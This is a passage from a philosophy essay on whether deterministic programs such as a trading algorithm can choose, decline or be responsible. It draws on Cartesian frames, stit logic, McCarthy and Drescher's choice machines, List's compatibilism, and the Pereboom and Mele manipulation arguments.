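She controls whether she has an umbrella, because the first row ensures it and the second prevents it. She doesn't control whether it rains, because each row has one rainy world and one sunny one. Suppose she gets wet only if it rains and she has no umbrella. Then she can ensure that she stays dry by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent it, because it may be sunny. She therefore doesn't control whether she stays dry, but she can decline to ensure it, so declining again requires less than control.

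Garrabrant adds two rows if the agent can see the weather before deciding whether to take her umbrella: "take it exactly when it rains" and "take it exactly when it's sunny". Each row is now a complete contingency plan, and the agent also controls whether she has her umbrella exactly when it rains. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's series, doesn't treat the two unconditional plans as more basic than the new ones.

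Garrabrant also uses plans like these to define observation. An agent observes whether S is true if, for any two of its options, it has a third that copies one when S is true and the other when S is false. He proves that an agent can't control anything it observes, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If it could, it would have a plan that makes S false whenever S is true, and true whenever S is false, which is impossible. So the clerk can base her decision on the price, but not on whether she is going to sell.

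The shareholder's four plans make the same kind of table, with "below 90" and "90 or above" in place of rain and sun. If the executor always obeys, the shareholder controls whether there is a sale, since one plan is to sell at any price and another is to hold at any price. If we add a column in which the clerk waits regardless of the instruction, the shareholder can still prevent a sale but can no longer ensure one. Garrabrant's example of this effect is a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, which leaves the agent in control of nothing.

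A theorist can delete the extra column by assuming that the clerk obeys, which gives the shareholder control again. Most people would leave the column out from the start for the standing order, although software can also fail.

Deleting rows from an agent's table represents a commitment. In the entry game, the incumbent's table starts with a row for fighting and a row for yielding. Head office then installs software that can't be switched off, which leaves only the row for fighting. An agent with one row may still ensure things, but it controls nothing, because control would require that row to lie both inside and outside the same set.

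Garrabrant and colleagues also use Newcomb's problem as an example. Their table has two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for whether the opaque box has money in it, and it favours taking both. But someone who trusts the predictor could draw a table with a single column, "the predictor is right", which favours taking one. Both tables are Cartesian frames, and choosing between them already means taking a side on how many boxes to take.

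### The standing order and the trading program

On Thursday, the standing order and the trading program both sell at 89. Suppose both run deterministically, whether or not the rest of the world does.

| Definition | Could the standing order have held? | Could the trading program have held? | Does the future have to be open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative stit | No | No | Yes, if histories are real possibilities |
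| McCarthy and Hayes | Yes, if you replace its output | Yes, if you replace its output | No |
| Cartesian frames | Yes, if its table includes a row for holding | Yes, if its table includes a row for holding | No |

In stit logic, the standing order and the trading program each have a Hobson's choice at 89, because their state and the price allow only one output. Neither sees to anything, even if the exchange might fail by chance. On McCarthy and Hayes's definition, both can hold instead of selling, because a different signal on the output wire would have stopped the sale. The definition of a Cartesian frame doesn't say which rows to include, so whoever draws the table could give the standing order two rows, "release the sale" and "don't", or only the one it follows. None of the three definitions therefore separates the standing order from the trading program, which the could-decline test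 was supposed to help do.

The definitions do distinguish planners from executors. When the shareholder leaves the standing order, that choice guarantees that the shares will be sold if the price falls below 90, but it doesn't guarantee a sale, since the price may stay up. In the deliberative sense, the shareholder therefore sees to the conditional but not to Thursday's sale, and on Thursday the standing order doesn't see to the sale either. Yet the shareholder controls whether there is a sale in Garrabrant's sense, because selling at any price was one of the plans available. The results differ because Garrabrant's definition considers what an agent could guarantee by some available choice, while the stit definition considers only what its actual choice guarantees.

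Stit logic needs an open future only under its intended interpretation. Formally, it needs a set of possibilities and a way of dividing them into groups. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) drops the branching tree and uses a single set of possible worlds, divided into cells that stand for each agent's choices. The proof about refraining would still work. A compatibilist could therefore take the possibilities to be whatever a good model allows, such as the endings of a game. The clerk would then have an option to wait even if determinism is true, but the standing order might have one too, if the model allows it to hold.

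Having a choice set in a formal model doesn't show that anything was chosen. In the earlier example of the thermostat that starts only when a speck of radium decays, histories in which it starts and histories in which it doesn't pass through the same moment. A logician who put them in separate groups and called these the thermostat's choices would have to say that it sees to it that the heating starts. Similarly, Garrabrant's mathematics allows the rows and columns of any frame to be swapped, and doing this to the umbrella table makes the weather the agent. The weather can then ensure rain and prevent rain, so it controls whether it rains, but nobody thinks it made a decision.

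*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* starts from an agent's freedom to choose between options and sets aside what the agent actually does. Stit logic also makes the division into choices part of the model. Assuming the options in this way isn't a mathematical mistake, and both approaches are useful for working out what follows once you have decided that something is an agent with certain options. But they can't be evidence for that decision.

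McCarthy and Hayes come closest to suggesting what is missing when they argue that their notion of "can" is, to a first approximation, the right one for a machine to use while it decides what to do by reasoning. Such a machine hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it makes sense for it to consider everything its outputs could achieve. The trading program works roughly like this, because it forecasts the results of selling and of holding before it does either. The standing order only compares the price with 90. A theorist can draw a two-row table for either, but only the trading program uses such a table to produce its output.

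## Can a deterministic program choose?

The trading program sold on Thursday because its forecast for selling was higher than its forecast for holding. If the program is deterministic, anyone with its code and data could have predicted that it would sell. That doesn't obviously mean the program couldn't have held. People are able to do many things that they certainly won't do, and compatibilists have long tried to explain what that ability is.

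### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

G. E. Moore put forward the conditional analysis in 1912, and A. J. Ayer took it up in 1954. On this analysis, "the clerk could have waited" means that she would have waited if she had chosen to. This is compatible with determinism, because the conditional can be true even if the past ensured that she would choose to sell.

The analysis also explains why the standing order doesn't count. It has no stage at which it chooses anything, so the condition "if it had chosen to" can't apply to it.

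In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin gave a case where the ability seems to be present but the conditional is false. A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. He may be right, since people sometimes fail at things they are able to do.

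In the 1960s, Keith Lehrer found cases of the opposite kind. A man can't bring himself to touch red sweets because they remind him of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, but he is unable to make that choice. Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts another of Lehrer's arguments into a test of meaning. Take two statements about the clerk:

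1. She doesn't try to wait.
2. If she doesn't try to wait, she can't wait.

Together they entail that she can't wait, but not that she would have failed if she had tried. So "she can wait" and "she would succeed if she tried" don't mean the same thing, whether or not the two statements are true of any real clerk.

More recent compatibilists, such as Michael Fara in 2008, replace the conditional with a disposition. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Similarly, the golfer can miss one putt and still be disposed to hole short putts when he tries. This deals with Austin's case but handles Lehrer's argument less well, because the two statements about the clerk don't rule out her being disposed to wait when she tries. List adds the case of a pianist who can generally play a Beethoven sonata without a mistake but freezes at an audition. She keeps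 her general disposition, but she can do little at that moment to play better.

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a definition. Maier's *Options and Agency* takes options as basic rather than reducing them to conditionals or dispositions, so these counterexamples don't apply to it. According to List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), Maier also applies his view to software, arguing that AI systems can have free will because the models of decision theory apply to them, and that deterministic hardware doesn't rule this out. But a theorist can write down options for anything, even the weather, so someone who doubts that the trading program has options will want to know what happens inside it that could count as choosing.

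### Choosing as a kind of computation

The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls systems that choose "choice machines". In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a virtual world in which a program determines everything that happens. An agent can step one way and reach some fruit, or step the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case, prefers the fruit, and steps towards it. Drescher says that choosing consists of this process. A program that adds up a list of numbers really adds them, even though the total is already determined, and he thinks that the agent likewise really chooses.

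A situation-action machine, by contrast, goes straight from some feature of its situation to an act, without evaluating what the act would lead to. John McCarthy, who credits Drescher with this contrast, uses a similar one in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) to define a minimal kind of free will. On his account, an animal that blinks when something flies at its eye exercises no free will, but one that weighs the danger to its eyes before pushing through bushes does. By this standard, the standing order is a situation-action machine and the trading program is a choice machine.

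McCarthy writes the process as two formulas in the situation calculus, a logic for describing which situation results from which event. Let Result(a, s) be the situation that would follow if the system did a in situation s. For the trading program, the formulas amount to this:

- Choose(sell, hold, s) = sell, if the program prefers Result(sell, s) to Result(hold, s); otherwise it is hold.
- In situation s, the program does Choose(sell, hold, s).

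The function Result gives an outcome for each act but doesn't specify which act will occur, so McCarthy calls this part a nondeterministic theory. The formulas then select one act, which makes the theory as a whole deterministic. A deterministic system can therefore use a nondeterministic theory as a tool. McCarthy (2000), an earlier paper on free will for robots, has the motto "I can, but I won't." The program could report something similar about holding, if it had a way to report on itself.

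In online discussions of decision theory, systems of this type are also called could/should agents. Such an agent lists the acts it could do, estimates what would happen if it did each one, and does the one it should, meaning the one whose estimated outcome scores highest. This definition is too easy to meet. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to the standing order, so that whenever the price is below 90 it gives selling a score of 1 and holding a score of 0, and then picks the higher score. It now has a list, scores and a comparison, but it is still the same standing order. The definition therefore also has to require that the scores depend on what the acts would lead to.

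McCarthy's definition leaves out a lot of human behaviour, as he knows. With practice, people often stop comparing options and respond automatically. A clerk who has entered ten thousand sales may enter the next one without considering anything else, but she still enters it on purpose. The definition therefore seems to fit choosing better than acting in general, much as declining seemed to require more than acting did.

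### One decision, step by step

Here is what the trading program might have done on Thursday, with some invented figures:

1. The price reaches 89, which is below 90, so the program starts.
2. It lists two acts, selling and holding.
3. It estimates that selling will bring in 89 per share.
4. It estimates what a share will be worth in a week if it holds. Its market model gives a 40% chance of 94 and a 60% chance of 83, which comes to 0.4 × 94 + 0.6 × 83 = 87.4.
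5. It compares 89 with 87.4 and stores the result, "sell".
6. It sends the order.

Given those data, the program was always going to sell. At step 4 it still works out what would happen if it held, and the result, 87.4, is part of the reason it sells. If the chance of recovery had been 60%, the estimate for holding would have been 89.6 and the program would have held. Drescher makes the same point about the cliff. The agent stays back from the edge because it has worked out what would happen if it stepped over.

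A programmer can't save time by having the program skip evaluating the acts it won't take, because the program selects an act only at step 5, which needs the estimate from step 4. If the programmer deleted holding from the list, the program would sell at every price below 90, like the standing order.

Telling the program in advance that it is going to sell wouldn't help it choose. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A program that accepted as fact that it won't hold could therefore prove both "if I hold, each share will be worth a thousand" and "if I hold, each share will be worth nothing". A program designed to do whatever it predicts it will do would be no better off, since either "I will sell" or "I will hold" would come true if the program predicted it. The trading program avoids both problems because its market model takes the act as an input and doesn't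 contain the program itself. McCarthy says that the situations an agent considers are approximations good enough to decide with, rather than full states of the world. Drescher admits that he has no exact theory of the "would" in "what would happen if I did this".

The program has to treat holding as possible while it decides, but that doesn't make holding possible, because its list of options can be wrong. If the exchange had suspended trading a moment earlier, selling would still have been on the list, but the program couldn't have sold. The list can also omit options. If the exchange accepts orders to sell half a position, selling half may be open to the program in some sense, although the program never considers it.

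Lehrer's objection also applies to a test that requires both that the act is on the list and that the program would have done it if the comparison had favoured it. The second requirement is the conditional analysis with "the comparison favoured it" in place of "chose it". Holding passes this test, because a result of "hold" at step 5 would have stopped the sale. But suppose a bug makes the program value holding at 0 whatever the data. The program would still have held if the comparison had favoured holding, but the comparison can never favour it, just as the man can never choose the red sweet.

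A defender can answer that the working program differs from the faulty one because its comparison favours holding with some other data. That difference is real, and probably the one a customer would care about, but it doesn't show that the working program could have held with Thursday's data.

### A table with the same outputs

An engineer could also replace the forecast with a long table that lists "sell" or "hold" for every possible set of data. If she filled it in correctly, its output would match the trading program's every time without comparing anything, which raises the question of why the comparison should matter.

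For McCarthy, free will depends on a system's structure, not just its behaviour. He accepts that a program can produce the same outputs whether or not it considers its moves. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a program can look up each move in a table. McCarthy says that this program would lack free will in his sense, while one that considers its moves would have it. He says the same of the tables that Ken Thompson built for chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

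A program that only looks up its responses in a table is less common than it sounds, because the table can become too large. If the program's forecast depends on the last twenty closing prices, and each could have any of 10,000 values, the table needs 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ entries, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A system that handles so many situations well is very unlikely to be looking them all up. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to compare options, but it doesn't answer an objection that depends only on the table being possible.

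A better answer is that the table's entries record the results of earlier comparisons. Thompson produced his by working backwards from finished games, so a computer had already compared the moves before anyone used the table. Similarly, the engineer would have to run the trading program, or something like it, to fill in each row. The table then carries out those results, as the standing order carries out the results of the shareholder's comparisons. If the programmer later finds the market model too pessimistic and corrects one number in it, the trading program will use the correction immediately, but somebody will have to recompute the table.

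A table could have entries that nobody computed and that are right only by luck. Then no comparison took place anywhere, and it seems right to say that nothing chose, however good the trades were. This distinction is irrelevant to someone who only wants to predict the trades, but it matters for the could-decline test. Declining an act requires some grasp of it, and a table that returns "sell" has no entry for what would have happened otherwise.

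### Open at one level and fixed at another

List wants to show more than that a deterministic system can run through its alternatives. He thinks that free will requires an outright possibility of doing otherwise, and that there can be one even if physics is deterministic. He has developed the argument in an article published in 2014, a book in 2019 and his later work on AI. In List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

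- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** At least sometimes, it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its intentions make the difference to what it does. If the clerk hadn't intended to sell, she wouldn't have pressed the key, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances she would still have pressed it.

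List argues that explaining behaviour by the first condition already assumes the second. To explain why a shopper bought tea, an economist assumes that the shopper could have bought coffee instead, that she rated the two, and that she chose tea as a result. One of List's examples is asking why an automated trading system made a trade rather than refraining, which assumes that it could have refrained.

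The levels argument is meant to show that such possibilities can exist in a deterministic world. A critical article, *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), reduces List's model to four physical states, which can also be applied to the clerk. Each state specifies every particle in the clerk and her surroundings.

| Physical state at 11:59 | Physical state at noon | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | m₃ | Sells |
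| m₂ | m₄ | Waits |

The clerk has seen the price of 89, knows her instructions and half suspects a fault in the data. She could be in either of two physical states, m₁ or m₂, which differ only in the positions of a few molecules in her brain. By the laws of physics, m₁ always leads to m₃, in which she sells, and m₂ always leads to m₄, in which she waits. A psychologist would describe m₁ and m₂ in the same way, so we can group them into one coarser state, A = {m₁, m₂}. Selling is then B = {m₃} and waiting is C = {m₄}. One coarse state can lead to another if at least one of its physical states leads to a physical state in the other. A can therefore lead to B or C, so at the level of psychology the clerk can sell or wait, although each physical state has only one successor.

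Scientists often group states like this. For instance, a gas has the same temperature under a huge number of arrangements of its molecules. The grouping doesn't guarantee that more than one outcome is possible, because if m₁ and m₂ both led to a sale, A would have only one successor. List accepts that a successful deterministic psychology would refute his view.

But grouping states proves very little by itself. If every price from 85 to 95 counts as "around 90", the standing order may sell or hold when the price is around 90, yet nobody would conclude that it has options. List could reply that this grouping is not part of any good theory of the standing order, whose behaviour follows from the exact price and one line of code. That seems right, but it means the argument depends on which descriptions are needed to explain a system. The grouping shows only that those descriptions are consistent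 with determinism.

If we say only that the trading program aims to make money and that the price is 89, it may sell or hold, depending on the earlier prices it has stored. If we add that it expects 89 from selling and 87.4 from holding, it can only sell. These expectations are the closest thing it has to beliefs, so a description of it as an agent can hardly leave them out. The program may therefore be deterministic even at the level where List looks for options.

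List might answer that holding is still an option because decision theory includes it as one, even if the program is certain to reject it. He always orders a drink without alcohol, and he says that he could order another kind even though his friends can predict his order. But then something is an option because a theory of choice includes it, which is different from a coarse state having two successors. The four-state example supports only the second idea.

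### Is the openness real?

One objection is that the clerk's two possibilities may only reflect what a psychologist doesn't know, since finding out that she was in m₁ would rule out waiting. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that this only restates that physics is deterministic, which he has granted. Openness at the higher level means that A doesn't determine what comes next, and that remains true however much anyone learns about m₁. He also points out that there may be no lowest level of description. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, in which case neither kind could be singled out as the real one.

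The first part of the reply is correct, since somebody who knew everything would agree that A has two successors. But A is a kind of state, which the clerk shares with other possible clerks, and her exact state on Thursday was m₁. The objection is best put as a doubt about whether her abilities depend on the kind of state she was in or on the exact state.

Alfred Mele and Gregg Caruso worry that this kind of openness makes the choice a matter of luck. Only a few molecules separate m₁ from m₂, so the clerk again looks rather like the radium atom. List answers that having several options isn't the same as behaving randomly. In his view, the clerk controls the sale if she endorses selling and chooses on that basis, if she could also have done something else, and if her intention makes the difference to what she does. This shows how her intention can control the sale once she has it, but not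 why she formed it in m₁ and not in m₂.

Critics also deny that a useful description must be a true one. List responds that we have reason to believe in whatever is indispensable to our best explanations. Scientists believe in electrons because they are indispensable to their best theories, and in unemployment because it is indispensable to economics, though it appears nowhere in quantum mechanics. Agents with options are likewise indispensable to the best explanations of human behaviour. If two taxi drivers take List to two different stations on different days, a physicist could hardly say what the journeys had in common, but anyone can easily say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. List concludes that it is reasonable, at least provisionally, to believe in the options too.

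Gideon Rosen asks whether these explanations need real options or only options that the agent believes it has. The question is pressing for the trading program because its stored estimate of 87.4 helped to produce the sale, and would have done so whether or not the program could really have held. List replies that decision theorists separate the options people have from the ones they notice. A shopper in front of forty kinds of cereal may consider only three, and a theorist may need the other thirty-seven to explain what she missed. He adds that treating all options as imaginary would mean that people are always mistaken when they deliberate, and that nobody should accept this unless determinism forces them to. The cereal example does show that theorists need a notion of options beyond those the agent has in mind. But they could use McCarthy and Hayes's notion, on which a machine can do whatever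 its outputs could bring about, and that isn't the outright possibility List wants.

If a good explanation is enough, the standard may also be too easy to meet. Someone could explain a thermostat by saying that it "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold. List answers that a system should count only if explaining it as an agent works better than explaining it without agency, so he excludes thermostats and chess computers. An engineer could describe a chess computer by a rule that takes each position to the next one, without mentioning options. McCarthy, by contrast, says that chess programs have free will because they compare moves.

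List's exclusion of chess computers is hard to defend by his own standard. A rule that listed the program's move for every position would be a table far too large to make. A shorter rule would have to mention the moves the program considers and how it scores them, and List admits in a footnote that this may not really eliminate the language of choice. Dennett found only the intentional stance workable for predicting a good chess computer. List also says that a system too complex for any other practical explanation could qualify, and by that test a strong chess program seems to have a better claim than the trading program, whose whole decision fits in six steps.

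Oddly, this implies that a program could lose its options when somebody finds a simpler way to explain it. List sensibly replies that the explanation is evidence of a system's free will, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, and needn't be what free will consists in. But then he still has to say what free will does consist in, and for a program the comparison of alternatives is an obvious candidate.

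Others want to add a condition. *Choice Paralysis* (MacBride, 2023) argues that only conscious experience can settle what a system's beliefs and desires are about, so a system without it might have possibilities open to it but be unable to choose between them. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that List's conditions capture only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without supervision, and that free will also requires the ability to revise those goals. List treats consciousness as a separate matter. He also distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires moral understanding as well. The dispute has some urgency because, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela finds that some AI agents already satisfy all three conditions.

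### What to hold fixed

Incompatibilists have a more basic complaint. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument starts from the claim that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. Np means "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether p". P describes the whole world before there were people, L states the laws of nature, and Q is "the clerk sells". Van Inwagen's first rule is that if p is logically necessary, then Np. His second is that if Np and N(if p then q), then Nq.

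1. If determinism is true, it is logically necessary that if P and L, then Q.
2. So it is logically necessary that if P, then (if L then Q).
3. By the first rule, N(if P, then (if L then Q)).
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. By the second rule, N(if L then Q).
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. By the second rule again, NQ, so nobody has a choice about whether the clerk sells.

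Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the second rule, and van Inwagen revised the argument to avoid it. List objects instead that the argument makes a category mistake, because it puts statements about physics inside an operator about what agents can choose.

*No Easy Compatibilism* answers that separating the levels doesn't remove the problem. The clerk was in m₁, which leads only to a sale. For her to have waited, she would have had to be in m₂, and then either the past or the laws would have been different. Older compatibilists openly accept one of these consequences and try to defend it. According to the article, List needs one of them too, but doesn't say which or argue for it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that determinism in physics rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency. *Compatibilist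 Libertarianism*, another critical article, reaches a similar conclusion from an example meant to show that physical facts bear on what an agent can do.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, hold that an agent has alternatives if both a possible world where she does the act and one where she doesn't are accessible to her. In the disagreement here, a world where the clerk waits is accessible if only A has to stay the same, but not if m₁ does. The four-state example can't settle which requirement is right, because it was built to show the consequences of each. The critics seem right that List needs a separate reason for holding only A fixed.

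Drescher accepts the consequence that they say List avoids. He imagines a property that a past state of the universe has if the laws imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had that property a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, it didn't. He can't change the past or cause it to have been one way rather than the other, but he says he has as much choice about whether the universe had the property as about raising his hand. The clerk could say the same about m₁, since if she had waited, she would have been in m₂ all along. Many people will find this hard to believe because it rejects step 4, which looks like the safest step in the argument.

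The trading program gives a reason to side at least partly with Drescher. When it estimates the value of holding, it keeps the price and the market model fixed, but not its own exact state, because that state already implies that it will sell. If it kept that state fixed too, it would have no alternative to compare with selling. An incompatibilist can agree that this is the right way to decide and still say that the program is considering something it can't do, and that the clerk is too if determinism is true.

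## If a designer wrote the program, whose choice is it?

Even if the trading program did compare selling with holding on Thursday, a programmer had supplied the market model, listed the two acts and made the program take whichever got the higher figure. She wrote a contingency plan covering every possible run of prices, including Thursday's. So it can look as if the program only carried out choices she had already made.

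### From Lovelace to Putnam

This worry is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She made these remarks in the notes to her English translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the engine.

Turing (1950), who called this Lady Lovelace's objection, replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to credit him, not the machine, for the surprise. But he thought they wrongly assumed that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its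 answers to predict new ones.

A programmer may therefore have little idea what she has told the machine to do. That weakens the claim that she chose its behavior, but it doesn't show that the machine chose it, since nobody thinks the Manchester program chose its numbers, however hard they were to predict.

Paul Ziff put the worry more bluntly in a 1959 paper on the feelings of robots. According to *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), Ziff mainly claimed that only living things can literally feel or reason, but he also argued that robots do what their makers program them to do. A maker could program a robot to act tired after lifting a feather, and its apparent tiredness would then be only a programmed performance. Ziff concluded that there are psychological truths about the people who make robots, but none about the robots themselves.

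Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, answers two arguments of this kind, though he doesn't attribute them to Ziff. One is that a robot "plays" behaviour as a gramophone record plays music, so anyone who laughs at its joke is really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam replies that this doesn't apply to robots that learn. If a robot grows up among people and then makes a joke, the programmer didn't invent the joke, only a system that could learn to make jokes.

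The other argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. Putnam imagines a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen but leaves him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal. The man would still be a person, so being reprogrammable doesn't show that something lacks a character of its own.

Putnam also thinks both arguments share a worse fault. They rely on the robot being a deterministic artefact whose maker planned its behaviour, but people might turn out to be like that too. If we discovered that creators had made us and foreseen everything we say, it would be absurd to conclude that we had never been conscious.

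That seems right about consciousness, which was Putnam's subject, but less obviously right about choice. Someone who learned that a creator had planned her every word might be sure she was conscious and still wonder whether her decisions had been her own.

### Plum and Ernie

Philosophers who think determinism rules out moral responsibility have built arguments on that doubt. Søvik (2022), in *Free Will*, quotes the best-known set of cases, by Derk Pereboom. In all of them, a man called Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill White. He meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for acting freely. He approves of his desire to kill, the desire isn't irresistible, selfish reasoning is in character for him, and the same kind of reasoning would have led him to spare White if his reasons had been different. Only the origin of his reasoning varies:

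1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he is bound to decide to kill. Otherwise he would have spared White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, so that he will reason in this way when the time comes.
3. Plum's community trains him, before he is able to resist, and the training has the same effect.
4. Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature have the same effect.

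Plum doesn't seem responsible in case 1. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. If determinism is true, everybody is in the same position as Plum in case 4, so nobody is responsible for anything.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one strange case. A goddess in a deterministic universe wants a certain thing to happen many years from now. She makes a zygote with exactly the right structure, in the right place at the right time, because she knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do it. In Søvik's version, Ernie kills his grandmother. The argument has two premises:

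1. Ernie isn't responsible for the killing, because the goddess planned his life so that it would happen.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe.

If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

A compatibilist can reject the first premise and say that Ernie acts freely. They can likewise argue through Pereboom's series in reverse: Plum is responsible in case 4, nothing relevant changes between neighbouring cases, and so he is responsible in case 1 as well. It is easier to believe that Ernie acts freely than that Plum is responsible in case 1. Ernie had a childhood and years to think about how to live, and the only odd thing about him is why he exists, whereas Plum would have spared White if nobody had pressed the button.

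The alternative is to find a relevant difference. Mele supplied one in a 1995 book, with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed to replace her values with Ann's. Afterwards, Beth approves of her new life as fully as Ann does of hers. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

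This explains what is wrong in case 1, where the neuroscientists override the way Plum would otherwise have reasoned. It doesn't help with Ernie, who had no values for the goddess to override. If a bolt of lightning had affected Plum's brain exactly as the button did, he would hardly seem more to blame, although nobody would have intended the killing. This counts against saying that Ernie is different because somebody else intended the killing, as a compatibilist might.

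It seems reasonable to use both replies and say that Ernie is responsible and that Plum in case 1 is not. Pereboom can then fairly ask where in the series Plum becomes responsible. Plum may become responsible gradually, as he has more chance to examine the influences on him.

None of this does much to threaten agency. Pereboom describes Plum as deliberating, deciding and killing, which is enough for the standard account of action. Beth writes her papers herself, even though the dean is the reason she writes so many. In case 1, the button only makes Plum's reasoning more selfish. He still does the reasoning, which is a reason to think he acts even if Alvarez is right to doubt that stimulating a person's brain can produce a choice. Steward would deny that anyone acts in Ernie's universe, but only because it is deterministic, so the goddess makes no difference. And if the goddess killed the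 grandmother by making Ernie, Ernie may still have killed her too, just as the clerk still did something when the shareholder sold the shares.

### Robots with engineered values

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something that robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to suffer, and engineers reply that they will build it in. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the engineers succeed, and that the robot is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it still may not be responsible, because engineering a mind is more like what the dean did to Beth than like growing up.

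Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's idea of a compelled attitude. A person's value or preference is unsheddable if her own psychology stops her from doing anything that would enable her to lose it. It is compelled if it also came from a process that she didn't arrange and that bypassed her control over her own mind. Mele extends this to a being that a devil creates with unsheddable values, even though the being had no earlier control to bypass. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like that being, and contrast them with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist.

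On this view, learning doesn't make a robot's choices its own. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that scores how well it is doing. Without one, it would have no motive to learn or do anything else. Engineers write that rule, and the robot can't get rid of it.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that genes and upbringing shape people too, and they answer that the kind of influence matters, not whether there is one. But they also say that the source of a compelled attitude needn't be an agent. A baby is born with hunger and a dislike of pain, which it didn't choose and will never entirely lose. If compulsion doesn't require an agent, it is hard to see why these attitudes don't count as compelled. If it does, Putnam's point applies, because people would lose their responsibility on finding out that somebody made them. In *Designing responsible agents*,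 Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though how hard they are to design depends on what one says about cases like Ernie's.

The argument is about responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä allow that robots make decisions and plans, and even that they can omit to do things.

### What would make a plan the system's own?

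Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition, because it runs once and stops, and its output doesn't normally affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat does meet it, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

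The word "own" adds very little to the definition, since they allow another agent to have built in the agenda. The definition also gives an odd result for the standing order. If the order makes one small sale and expires, it never senses any effect of the sale, so it isn't an agent. A version that kept trading in amounts large enough to move the price would be an agent, even though the shareholder would have chosen its rule in the same way.

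*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* uses "own" in a stricter sense, in which an animal's aims are its own because they grow out of its needs as a living thing. When a robot on an assembly line keeps failing to weld a badly placed joint, any frustrated intentions belong to the people who run the line. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg, whom the article criticises, agreed that a thinking machine would need interests of its own, but thought that whether somebody had manufactured it mattered no more than its colour. His view seems better, because it separates an aim's origin from the question of whose interest it serves. A goddess arranged for Ernie to have his aims, but they are his own in the sense that his life goes well or badly depending on whether he achieves them. The trading program's aims are not its own in this sense, because nothing goes badly for it when it loses the shareholder's money.

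Learning from experience is another candidate. Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. But learning can be very simple. Suppose the shareholder owns several lots of shares and lets the standing order adjust its threshold, which starts at 90, goes up by 1 after each sale that turns out well, and goes down by 1 after each that turns out badly. After three sales there are 2³ = 8 possible records of success and failure, and the threshold is 87, 89, 91 or 93. After twenty sales there are more than a million possible records, but only 21 possible thresholds, from 70 to 110. The order has learned from experience, yet the shareholder could have written down everything it might do.

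*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, developed its own way of evaluating positions and made entirely new moves. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. They had chosen the game, the learning method and the aim of winning, but not the moves.

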